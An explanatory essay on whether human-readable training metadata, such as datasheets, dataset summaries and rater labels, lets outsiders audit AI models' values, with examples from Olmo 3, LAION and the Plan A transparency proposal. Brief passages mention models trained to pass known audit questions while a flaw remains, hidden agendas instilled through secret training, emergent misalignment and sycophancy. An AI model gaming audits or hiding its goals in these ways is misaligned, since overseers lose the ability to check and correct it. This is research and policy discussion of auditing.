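# Whether human-readable training metadata enables external audit of model values

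## What training metadata, model values and an external audit are

Training metadata is information about the data a developer used to train an AI model: where the text came from, how the developer sorted and filtered it, and what instructions the developer gave to the people or programs that judged the model's answers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. Much of the pressure for these documents comes from worries about copyright and privacy. A more ambitious hope is that people outside the company can use them to learn what a model will treat as important, and can object with good grounds when the model behaves badly.

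Researchers disagree about whether that hope is realistic. In Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), Yacine Jernite called AI systems "first and foremost a representation of their training datasets", so governing a model requires knowing what is in its data. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues asked whether access to the training data would let an auditor establish that a system meets given criteria. They answered "In short, no", because the same dataset can produce both a discriminatory hiring system and a fair one. They were discussing access to the data itself, and a description of the data contains less information. Commercial interests intensify the dispute. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a battle over training data in courts, standards bodies and legislatures,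 where copyright holders want payment and AI developers want more freedom to use what they find.

### How training produces metadata

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one in stages, and each stage leaves different records. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and code for every stage and described both at length in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

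In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts it to predict each next one. The most basic metadata from this stage is a list of sources with their shares. For Olmo 3, 76.1% of the pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code on GitHub. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that naming Common Crawl does not show which material the developer selected or what it did to that material. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, and 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty, reached the final pretraining mix.

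The developers tagged the pages to choose among them. One program sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as "Politics" or "Adult Content". Another scored them for quality, and the developers split each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave 480 bins. The topic scheme comes from *Organize the Web* (2025), which used large language models to annotate web pages and then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the annotations. A high quality score means only that a page resembles the positive examples used to train the quality classifier, which were collections of instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. The negative examples came from general web text.

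A fixed scheme of this kind is called a taxonomy. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents from the company Essential AI, defines a taxonomy as a finite set of categories, each with its own finite set of labels. Every document receives one primary label and at most one secondary label in each category. The designers fix all categories and labels in advance, so no label can record a distinction they left out. Essential-Web has twelve categories, including subject matter (as fine as "512 - Algebra"), type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. None covers what a document praises or condemns, so an essay supporting a war and an essay opposing it could carry identical labels.

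After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of chosen example answers. The metadata for this stage is usually a table of prompt collections with counts and categories. For example, the developers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons step by step, on about 2.27 million examples and listed about 90,000 of them (4%) under "Safety". According to a processing note, they also removed examples with an excessive number of Chinese characters or "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains". The note mentions values explicitly, but a reader would have to check the filter scripts to learn which values counted.

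The developer then trains the model on preferences. Each record usually contains a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones, either directly or through a reward model that learns to score answers. When people label the answers, the metadata includes their instructions, the harm categories they worked with (such as violence or self-harm) and some information about who they were. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers took every "chosen" answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and every "rejected" answer from a much smaller one, on the theory that a consistent gap in ability teaches better reasoning. Nobody compared the two answers, but a reader who saw the labels without this explanation would assume they recorded judgments.

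A developer may have an overall document, separate from the individual datasets, that describes how the finished model should behave. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calls such a document an alignment target and gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as examples. In some training methods, a language model grades answers against the target's principles, so the target also serves as an annotation rule.

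Each training stage needs its own records, since, as Islam and Zaman note, an account of later alignment work is no substitute for an account of pretraining. Outsiders also cannot recover everything from the finished system. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and they observe that nobody can deduce from a system's components how people annotated its data. If the developer does not record this at the time, it may be very hard to reconstruct. They also distinguish documenting from publishing, since a company can keep excellent internal records without releasing them.

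### Levels of disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort disclosures by what the developer hands over.

| Level | What the outsider receives | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | A description of the dataset | Size, sources, filtering, use of synthetic or personal data |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain | Collection methods, consent, licenses, vendors, pay of data workers |
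| 2a | Answers to membership queries | Yes or no to whether a given book is in the data |
| 2b | Part of the data | A sample, or the prompts that generated synthetic text |
| 2c | All of the data | The full dataset for one or more stages of training |

Human-readable metadata belongs to level 1. Comparing it with level 2 shows what an outsider gains by seeing the data as well as the description. Labels can belong to either level. A published count of pages labeled "Politics" is level 1, and the labeled pages themselves are level 2.

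The level an outsider needs depends on the purpose. Descriptions are enough to learn whether a dataset contains personal information. Checking whether it contains a particular person's name requires membership queries, and judging how well the data represent a population requires a large random sample or the whole set. Shen and colleagues argue that current laws require too little disclosure to meet their stated goals, which is one of three gaps they find in transparency policy. Even level 2c is not enough when the goal is a model free of bias or dangerous answers. They write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, because the developer can give some examples extra weight or change the training algorithm.

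They also split the checking of a disclosure into two tasks, confirming that the disclosed data went into training and confirming that nothing else did. The second is much harder because the checker has to guess what might be missing from the disclosure before testing for it.

### What counts as a model's values

Liu and colleagues borrow a definition of values from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, for whom they are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. Applying this definition to a model need not imply that it has feelings or convictions. Each scenario in their test consists of a situation, two possible actions and two values that recommend different actions. The model has to act, and a second language model scores how far the action accords with each value. The model's score for a value, such as honesty, is the average over all scenarios that involve that value,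 and lies between 0 and 1.

Models trained on the same alignment target can still differ in their values, which is a reason not to infer a model's values from its target. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off, and gave them to twelve models. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Five of the models were OpenAI's, all trained to comply with the same published specification, their shared alignment target. In 26,295 scenarios, at least two of those five still differed by three points or more. The researchers wrote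 many of the requests to push models toward extremes, so this count doesn't measure how often such models differ in ordinary use.

One weakness of measured behavior is that it varies with the method of measurement. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models show structured priorities when values conflict, and that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) deliberately varies the conditions across 36 scenario templates, for instance by giving the model a stakeholder's role to support or by forcing a binding choice under time pressure. A claim that a model puts honesty above loyalty is therefore incomplete unless it also states where and how the model was asked.

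### What an external audit has to achieve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures properties of a system or of the organization behind it. They define an audit as a systematic examination that may involve both. They say transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, and they want auditors of the most capable models to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) puts more emphasis on disclosure, defining a system as auditable to the extent that available and traceable information lets third parties probe, check and criticize it.

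The broadest workable definition of an external audit is any examination of a model by people who neither work for its developer nor answer to it. By that definition, a journalist with a dataset summary and chat access to the model can carry one out, though Brundage and colleagues would not accept it.

Such an audit can aim at prediction or contestation. For prediction, the auditor reads the metadata and writes down how the model will choose when values conflict, before seeing it act, then compares the predictions with the model's behavior. The metadata helps only if the auditor predicts better than someone who never read it. In contestation, someone objects to what a model did and cites grounds that the developer must answer, whether in court, before a regulator or in public. Cen and colleagues have doubts about prediction but think that disclosures about data help with contestation. For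 example, a person could challenge an automated decision by pointing to poorly cleaned data.

The two aims can differ widely, as in this invented record. A user writes that her father has dementia and still drives, and asks how to disable his car without him noticing. One answer is a refusal that suggests she talk to his doctor. The other makes the same suggestion but also explains how to disconnect the battery. A rater prefers the refusal, and the developer stores the pair with the label "harmless".

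An outsider learns from this that the developer collects judgments about harm and that the rater preferred the refusal in this case. The label doesn't specify whose harm the rater had in mind. It could be harm to the deceived father, or to the company if its product gives advice on tampering with cars, though other drivers would have been safer with the second answer. The rater's instructions might settle this. The label also omits whether other raters agreed, how much weight the pair had relative to pairs labeled "helpful", and whether the rater simply liked the shorter answer. Training on the pair could teach a model to refuse questions about disabling cars, to protect old people's independence, or to send hard family problems to professionals. These lessons would lead to different answers if a son asked where to hide his father's car keys. All this assumes that the outsider can see the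 pair, but at level 1 they see only the name of the label and perhaps a count.

The record therefore gives an outsider little basis for prediction. They might guess that the model will refuse somewhat more often, but they could not say what it will do about the keys. But the daughter can use the record to ask the company what "harmless" meant, and why its idea of preventing harm left a dangerous driver on the road.

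Five conditions determine how much training metadata can help with either aim. The developer must publish a description of the data, and the description must be true. Outsiders must be able to check it without relying on the developer's word. It must be predictive, meaning that it carries information about behavior in cases the data did not contain. It must also be usable, so that a person with a complaint can turn it into a demand that somebody must meet. Prediction fails if the description is false, but contestation may still be possible, because a false public statement is itself a ground for complaint if someone can show that it is false.

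Studies of prediction often report AUROC or rank correlation. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Rank correlation, often written ρ, measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Liu and colleagues use rank correlation to test whether the similarity of two values predicts how training a model on one changes its adherence to the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values reached a correlation of 0.05, and similarity between patterns of activity inside the model reached 0.45. The ceiling for any method of that type was 0.89. The descriptions were of values, not datasets, so the 0.05 does not measure how well training metadata predicts these changes.

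## The case that published labels and taxonomies let outsiders audit values

The record in the dementia example revealed little because nobody had written down what "harmless" meant or who had applied the label. Supporters of disclosure think developers should publish this information. Bender and Friedman proposed an early format for it, the data statement, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). A data statement gives the curators' reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of both the speakers and the annotators. Every paper that uses the dataset then includes a summary of 60 to 100 words.

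Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for a set of about 19,000 tweets with hate speech labels. The curators had searched Twitter for contentious terms, starting from a list they gathered in feminist Facebook groups. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and the racist ones were mostly about Islam. The labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers and from 16 experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Thirteen of the experts were women, and most of the 16 were native speakers of Danish.

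A reader who has never seen one of these tweets can still guess that a program trained on the experts' labels will probably share their view of what counts as sexist and recognize hostility to Muslims better than hostility to other minorities. Supporters hope for similar inferences about much larger models. Bender and Friedman did not test such guesses. They thought nobody could test the effects of data statements before people adopted them, so they illustrated the benefits with invented scenarios. In one, a hospital in Abuja adopts an American system that tracks disease through tweets. The system performs badly because one component was trained on edited American and British English and discards most Nigerian tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have warned the hospital.

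### What the first proposals promised

Researchers proposed three other forms of documentation in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) followed the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) adapted the label used on food packaging. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards, which mainly describe the finished model, including how well it works for different groups of people.

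| Form | What it covers | Main intended readers | Use to outsiders, according to its authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data statement | Choice of texts, language variety, speakers, annotators, setting | Developers and users of language software | Makes "audits by users and others" possible |
| Datasheet | Motivation, composition, collection, processing and labeling, uses, distribution, maintenance | People who create a dataset and people who use it | May help policy makers, advocates and affected communities |
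| Nutrition label | Seven modules, from file size and license to computed statistics | Data specialists | Some modules can stand in for data the owner cannot release |
| Model card | Intended use, evaluation data, results by demographic group | Practitioners and people choosing a model | Allows comparison of models on ethics and fairness |

Bender and Friedman came closest to promising outside audits. Their real example was a program that scored restaurant reviews and rated Mexican restaurants too low. The program used numerical representations of words, and the researcher who diagnosed the fault needed to know that these came from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. The metadata helped explain a bias that someone had already noticed, which is easier than predicting one.

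Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted to change how people make datasets. They asked creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and opposed automating the answers because writing them was supposed to make creators reflect. They also said that datasheets are not meant to serve as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Holland and colleagues wanted their prototype, which handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, to help data specialists find problems before training a model. The model card proposal had nine sections, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts, and came with two worked examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. A list of error rates suits narrow tools like these, which have one task and a right answer.

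Most of the early promises about documentation concerned better practice among developers, and that emphasis has lasted. Winecoff and Bogen found four ways documentation is supposed to improve governance: informing people about risks and proper uses, helping teams work together, prompting ethical deliberation and supporting good development habits. Only the first depends much on readers outside the organization. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends datasheets so that the next user of a dataset does not have to reconstruct its makers' decisions.

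In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, some of whom had earlier proposed datasheets, nutrition labels and model cards, list evaluation and auditing among the purposes of documentation and say it can help people appeal a decision or seek redress for harm. They also want documentation to be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. Bender and Friedman had been more cautious about making it mandatory. In another of their scenarios, the field's main professional association requires data statements for publication. It then rejects papers from under-represented regions without review because their statements are missing or inadequate, and other researchers reuse old datasets so that they can copy the existing statements.

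### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these works support a four-premise argument for auditing a model's values from published descriptions, though none of them sets out a complete argument on its own.

1. Training data shapes how a model behaves.
2. Nobody can read trillions of words, but people can read a description of them.
3. A developer that publishes a description has made a public claim about its model.
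4. Outsiders can test that claim and dispute it.

Recent experiments support the widely held view that training data shapes a model's behavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on small datasets from a pool of 32 and tested them for 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The choice of dataset affected the results more than the choice of model or the behavior measured. They fine-tuned on only about 1,000 examples at a time, so their results do not show how strongly any one source shapes a model during pretraining.

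No one could read a trillion words of training data, which would take about 7,600 years at 250 words a minute without sleep. It is harder to know whether a description keeps the information that matters, but Chen and colleagues offer some encouragement. In their best method, a language model sampled a dataset and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns. A later step scored how strongly the data pushed toward each bad behavior, and a statistical model combined the scores with other information, such as how common each behavior was after earlier training runs. The forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out models and datasets, so a short written account can probably carry useful information about behavior. But the language model that wrote these reports had access to the data and was looking for corrupting patterns, whereas a developer's dataset summary usually lists sources and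 counts.

The more specific a description is, the more it gives outsiders to question. A company that says it used "publicly available web data" has claimed almost nothing. If it says that experts in intersectional feminism applied the hate speech labels, critics can ask why it chose them and whether other raters would have agreed. Supporters have therefore begun to ask for details that bear on values. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue of AI risks from IBM, lists how the data was labeled and by whom among the facts needed to understand a model's behavior. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers partly on whether they disclose the instructions they gave for producing each major source of human-generated data. Holland and colleagues also expected an indirect benefit, since people who know they will have to explain a dataset may collect it more carefully.

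The case depends mostly on the premise that outsiders can test the claim. This assumes more than the comparisons with electronics and food suggest. An engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor, and a laboratory can check the sugar content listed on a cereal box. But someone who doubts a dataset's datasheet needs the dataset, and the datasheet was meant for people who could not get the dataset or could not read it.

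One answer is to release the data too. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that trust should come from independent researchers examining the data, code and training process, not from a developer's assurances. This is a good argument for open models, but it implies that descriptions alone are not enough.

The other answer is to test the model against the description, which requires only the ability to use the model. Suppose the company in the dementia example had published instructions telling raters to count harm to third parties. The daughter could give the model twenty similar cases, involving relatives who should no longer drive, sail or keep a gun, and count how often its answers take other people's safety into account. If they rarely did, either the raters ignored the instructions or training on their labels failed to teach the model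 what the company intended. She could not tell which, but she would have documented a gap between the company's description and the model's behavior. This is the strongest version of the case when the goal is to contest a model's values, because the test works even if the data stays secret and the description predicts behavior poorly. The test does require a description specific enough for the model's answers to contradict it.

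### Current proposals

Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement for a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee, proposes a minimum that every developer could meet. Developers would list the datasets they used, with their sizes and purposes, and say where and under what conditions they obtained the sources for each one. For sensitive uses, the statement also recommends datasheets, computed measurements and direct access to data. One reason it gives for starting with data is that tests of finished models are immature and can mislead. A high score means little if the test questions were in the training set, and only information about the data can show whether they were. The statement calls the minimum necessary but not sufficient for good governance. It would provide little information about values, because it would show that a company trained on preference data and where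 that data came from, but would not oblige the company to publish what it told the raters.

The EU's requirement has a narrower purpose. Recital 107, in the AI Act's preamble, says the public summary should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. The summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources in prose. The recital does not mention predicting or judging a model's behavior, but the summary could still help with complaints about behavior where a legal right is at stake. Hugging Face argued in its earlier memo that deciding whether a developer took enough care to avoid discrimination requires assessing the developer's choices from dataset curation onward. Someone who simply thinks a model is too deferential to authority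 would have no legal right to invoke.

"Plan A", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is far more ambitious. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Chen and colleagues cite Plan A as a proposal to publish training data but not weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

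The plan's supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, is more restrictive about data. Its preferred option, "total research transparency", makes nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public, but keeps the weights and "significant fractions of the training data" in a closed database inside guarded datacenters, where no human may view them directly. A second internal database holds everything else, and anything in it can become public if someone asks. To prevent theft of the weights, the plan caps all outgoing information at about one megabyte per second and auctions the capacity. At that rate, a dataset of five trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, would take more than seven months to transfer out, even if nobody else used the connection.

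Under Plan A, much of what the public learned about training data would be descriptions. Outsiders could also choose what the descriptions cover. A member of the public could ask an AI system to search the internal records and write a short report, or buy computing time in the datacenter and run an analysis. American and Chinese monitors would log each step of training, so readers would not have to rely on the developer's word. These arrangements would address two weaknesses of the ordinary datasheet, whose writer chooses what to include and is usually the only one who can check it.

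The plan argues that a model's goals and personality "have to be trained in somehow", so a developer can hide an agenda by keeping part of the training secret. If the whole process were on record, anyone who suspected the company of misleading the public could follow a paper trail. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes the same point about regulators, whose work anyone could check against the public evidence. The plan's case is that total research transparency "basically kills this threat" of hidden agendas. That seems too strong, since the data that instilled the agenda could be in the closed database unless someone outside the company controls what goes there. Companies that cannot hide embarrassing results may also avoid research that could produce them, such as tests for misbehavior, as the plan acknowledges.

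### Who reads disclosures, and what a coarse summary is good for

Supporters of disclosure say that specialists read it on other people's behalf, in reply to the common objection that nobody reads it. Hugging Face names researchers, journalists and regulators as its intended readers. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Data Transparency* a December 2023 scandal in which LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, was found to contain over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. Stanford researchers could examine the dataset because it was open, but poor documentation made it hard to find out which other models had trained on it. A published list of each model's training datasets would have identified them.

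Holland and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that ordinary people read labels too. More than 80% of American consumers said they looked at nutrition labels, and about a third had stopped buying a food because of one. But unlike a shopper, who can pick another cereal, someone who learns that a chatbot was trained mostly on Common Crawl has no obvious next step, so the reply about specialists is more convincing.

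The other objection is that summaries are too coarse to reveal anything about values. Hugging Face concedes that any single document about millions or trillions of texts is "inherently limited". One remedy is to document a dataset in parts. The Pile, a large public text dataset, has a separate datasheet for each major component. Supporters also say that a coarse summary shows investigators where to look. If a list names the websites that contribute most to a web crawl, researchers can visit those sites and study their biases, and if it mentions a licensing deal, journalists can ask about the terms.

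Publishing the names of datasets works well for pretraining data from public sources, which outsiders can open themselves. It works less well for preference data that a company commissions and keeps, because investigators can ask the company about the data but can't examine it. Yet these preference judgments are often the most direct record of how the company wanted its model to choose.

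## The case that descriptions of training data are not enough

Critics of training metadata rarely want companies to publish less. Some want the data itself, because they think nobody can judge a description without it. Others argue that auditors could not tell how a model behaves even from the data, so they have to test the finished model. Still others doubt that any information changes much while the people who receive it have no power over the company.

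### A description inherits its author's blind spots

People who describe a dataset report what they thought to check. The nonprofit LAION built its datasets, including LAION-5B, from pairs of images and alt-text, the written descriptions that websites attach to pictures. It gave each image a safety score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe) and advised users to filter at 0.5. LAION reported that the classifier behind the scores was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labeled samples. But the classifier scored only the images, so a pair could pass as safe regardless of its text.

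In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 100,000 image-text pairs from each of the 160 files that make up two LAION datasets, and ran a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful. In the larger dataset, which has about two billion English pairs, 0.24% of the texts attached to supposedly safe images were probably hateful. At this scale, that comes to several million pairs. Some of the worst texts described sexual violence against women and accompanied inoffensive pictures.

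The audit also shows why a description of one dataset can mislead people about another. Both datasets came from Common Crawl. The program flagged 0.298% of texts in the smaller one, which has 400 million pairs, as hateful, aggressive or aimed at particular people. Extrapolating from the top of that estimate's margin of error gives 7.1 million flagged pairs in the larger dataset, but samples from the larger dataset pointed to at least 7.9 million. One possible reason is that LAION had lowered its threshold for how well a text must match its image from 0.30 to 0.28. A thorough summary would have mentioned the new threshold, but nobody could have worked out its effect from the summary.

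Access to the data also lets people disagree with the auditors. One example text in Birhane and colleagues' paper claims that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while tax hikes destroy American jobs. The program put the probability that it was hateful at 0.902. Many readers would call it a partisan headline, and they can dispute the score because they can see the text. A statistic on "hateful content" alone would have hidden where the program drew the line between political opinion and hate, which is a judgment about values.

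Fine-tuning data raises a further problem, because the people who describe a collection often did not make the datasets in it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the history of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. They started with fine-tuning data because developers increasingly use it to make models more helpful, less harmful and closer to human values. Developers combine and recombine such datasets, and information about their origins often gets lost, according to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*. The auditors had to rebuild that information with help from legal and AI experts. Their remedy included a tool that generates "Data Provenance Cards", which are better descriptions written by outsiders who had seen the data.

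Defenders of disclosure reply that developers can legally train on some data that they cannot legally publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had to decide whether an "open source" AI system must come with its training data. In its article *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, the organization considers a text that anyone can read online but whose owner has reserved all rights. It argues that training on the text would be legal if the owner had not opted out, but republishing it in a dataset would be illegal. A rule that required publication would therefore shut out developers who had broken no law. All Things Open adds that such a rule would exclude any system built on private medical records.

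The proposed alternative is "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It includes a list of all training data that is publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives an example in which a developer could meet the requirement by telling others enough to rebuild the system with Reddit pages from Common Crawl. This answers the worry about blind spots well, because readers who can collect the texts themselves no longer depend on what the author chose to check.

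The "substantially equivalent" standard may be too loose for an audit of values. LAION's two datasets came from the same source by nearly the same method, yet they differed in how much hateful text they contained. Another weakness is that nobody outside a company can collect its private preference data again.

Another practical reply is that full openness can discourage further disclosure. Stability AI disclosed that it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data. For a 2024 version, the company said only that it had used "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of LAION may explain the change, though this is a guess about the company's motives. When developers stop disclosing, researchers study substitutes. The Washington Post analyzed C4, a public web dataset,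 because it could not see ChatGPT's training data, and Hugging Face calls work of this kind "a necessary but insufficient approximation". An auditor may therefore learn more from an accurate list of what a company used than from complete access to someone else's data. Using complete access also takes a lot of storage and computing power. The larger LAION dataset takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues worked from samples because they lacked the computing power to go through all of it.

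### The same data can produce different models

In *Auditing AI*, Cen and colleagues argued that giving an auditor everything Birhane and colleagues ask for would still not settle whether a hiring system discriminates. Cen and Alur (2024) explain why in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A dataset does not determine a single model, which machine learning researchers call model multiplicity or underspecification. The developer also chooses an architecture, a learning algorithm and many settings, so models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness.

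Facebook's News Feed illustrates why choices other than the data matter. Around 2017, one formula for ranking posts gave a "reaction", such as the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, when its own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public heard about it from a whistleblower in 2021. Even a perfect description of the posts would not have revealed the fault, which lay in the weight. Likewise, a description of the pairs used in preference training would not reveal how heavily "harmless" pairs are weighted against "helpful" ones.

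Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, the ability to send a model any input and see its output. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. Unlike any description of training data, black-box access lets auditors test the system that people will use. It also lets the developer keep its trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer changes its training methods.

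Other researchers think that crash tests are too weak. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If the daughter in the dementia example asked twenty questions about dangerous relatives and got twenty sensible answers, the twenty-first could still be terrible. The choice of questions also biases the result. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well while the underlying flaw remains. This could happen even if, as Cen and Alur say, an AI system, unlike a hiring manager, can't misreport its preferences during a test.

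Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, illustrates what deeper access adds. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, but can only query it, has to collect examples and look for pandering. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which is stronger evidence than examples alone. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity, which most companies don't give to outsiders.

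The best defense of metadata comes from the same paper. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to a developer's documentation, methods, code, data and internal test results. They expect this information to help auditors design tests, notice warning signs and trace faults to their source. For instance, if the raters who judged a model's answers were an unrepresentative group, an auditor can guess which social biases to look for. Documentation can also resolve ambiguities that queries leave open. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, and the two cases support quite different conclusions about the model's values.

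Metadata can also answer questions about the developer that tests of the model cannot. Cen and Alur note that much of American law considers intent when assigning blame, and a finished model contains no record of what its makers intended. Someone who contests a decision may want to trace the choices that led to it, and instructions to raters and notes on filtering are better evidence of those choices than test results.

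Another reply is that the argument from multiplicity shows only that training data cannot establish how a particular model behaves, not that the data carry no information. That limit matters to a regulator who must decide whether a specific system broke the law. But Cen and colleagues themselves allow that an auditor might identify the "likely" models a dataset would produce, which is enough for deciding what to test first. In Chen and colleagues' forecasting experiments, the choice of fine-tuning dataset affected behavior more than the choice of model, which also suggests that many models can learn similar things from the same data. Prediction may be much harder in cases of emergent misalignment, where data with a narrow flaw lead to broad bad behavior that no honest description of the data would mention.

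The disagreement over access is partly about what an audit is for. Anyone who wants to judge a particular model needs access to it, and nothing in the replies above contradicts this. The case for metadata is that it makes tests of the model more efficient and their results easier to explain, which requires auditors to have both the metadata and the model.

### Information without power

Auditors who had the data, the model and good documentation could still publish their results and find that nothing happened. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that calls for transparency rest on an old assumption that people who can see a system will understand it and can then govern it. They describe ten ways this assumption fails. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have outlasted many calls for openness, partly because a fact often can't be traced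 to its source once it enters their market. An organization that has to share its records can bury the important pages in hundreds of reams of printouts. Transparency also shifts work onto individuals, who are expected to find the information, interpret it and choose accordingly.

Ananny and Crawford also doubt that seeing a system leads to understanding it. When Google's photo app labeled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say exactly where the fault lay. The example is evidence against relying on dataset audits and model tests as much as against relying on summaries. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around it, and asking who has the power to change it.

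Shen and colleagues argue more specifically that current laws leave three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. For example, the EU AI Act requires data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, to be "sufficiently representative", but no law entitles outsiders to the large sample they would need to check this. The enforcement gap is between requiring companies to disclose information and making sure they do so accurately. The impact gap is between disclosure and any change in how companies behave.

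Critics who consider disclosure insufficient draw their evidence on enforcement from food labels, the comparison its supporters favor most. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, a defense of California's AB 2013, likens the law's opponents to people who would stop you from knowing what is in your breakfast cereal. But that knowledge depends on accurate labels, and the American record on accuracy is poor. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, both stopped using random sampling to verify them. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

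US federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over false food labels. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease. Shen and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the government has left the accuracy of labels to the companies that print them.

Training data is harder to police than food because no test of a model can reveal whether raters were paid what the company reported or whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators will often have to wait for workers or suppliers to complain. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would most likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect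 those penalties and must show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, not just because their work was used. A full disclosure could also invite expensive copyright claims, so a developer may reasonably decide that staying silent is cheaper. The EU's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover make that choice less attractive.

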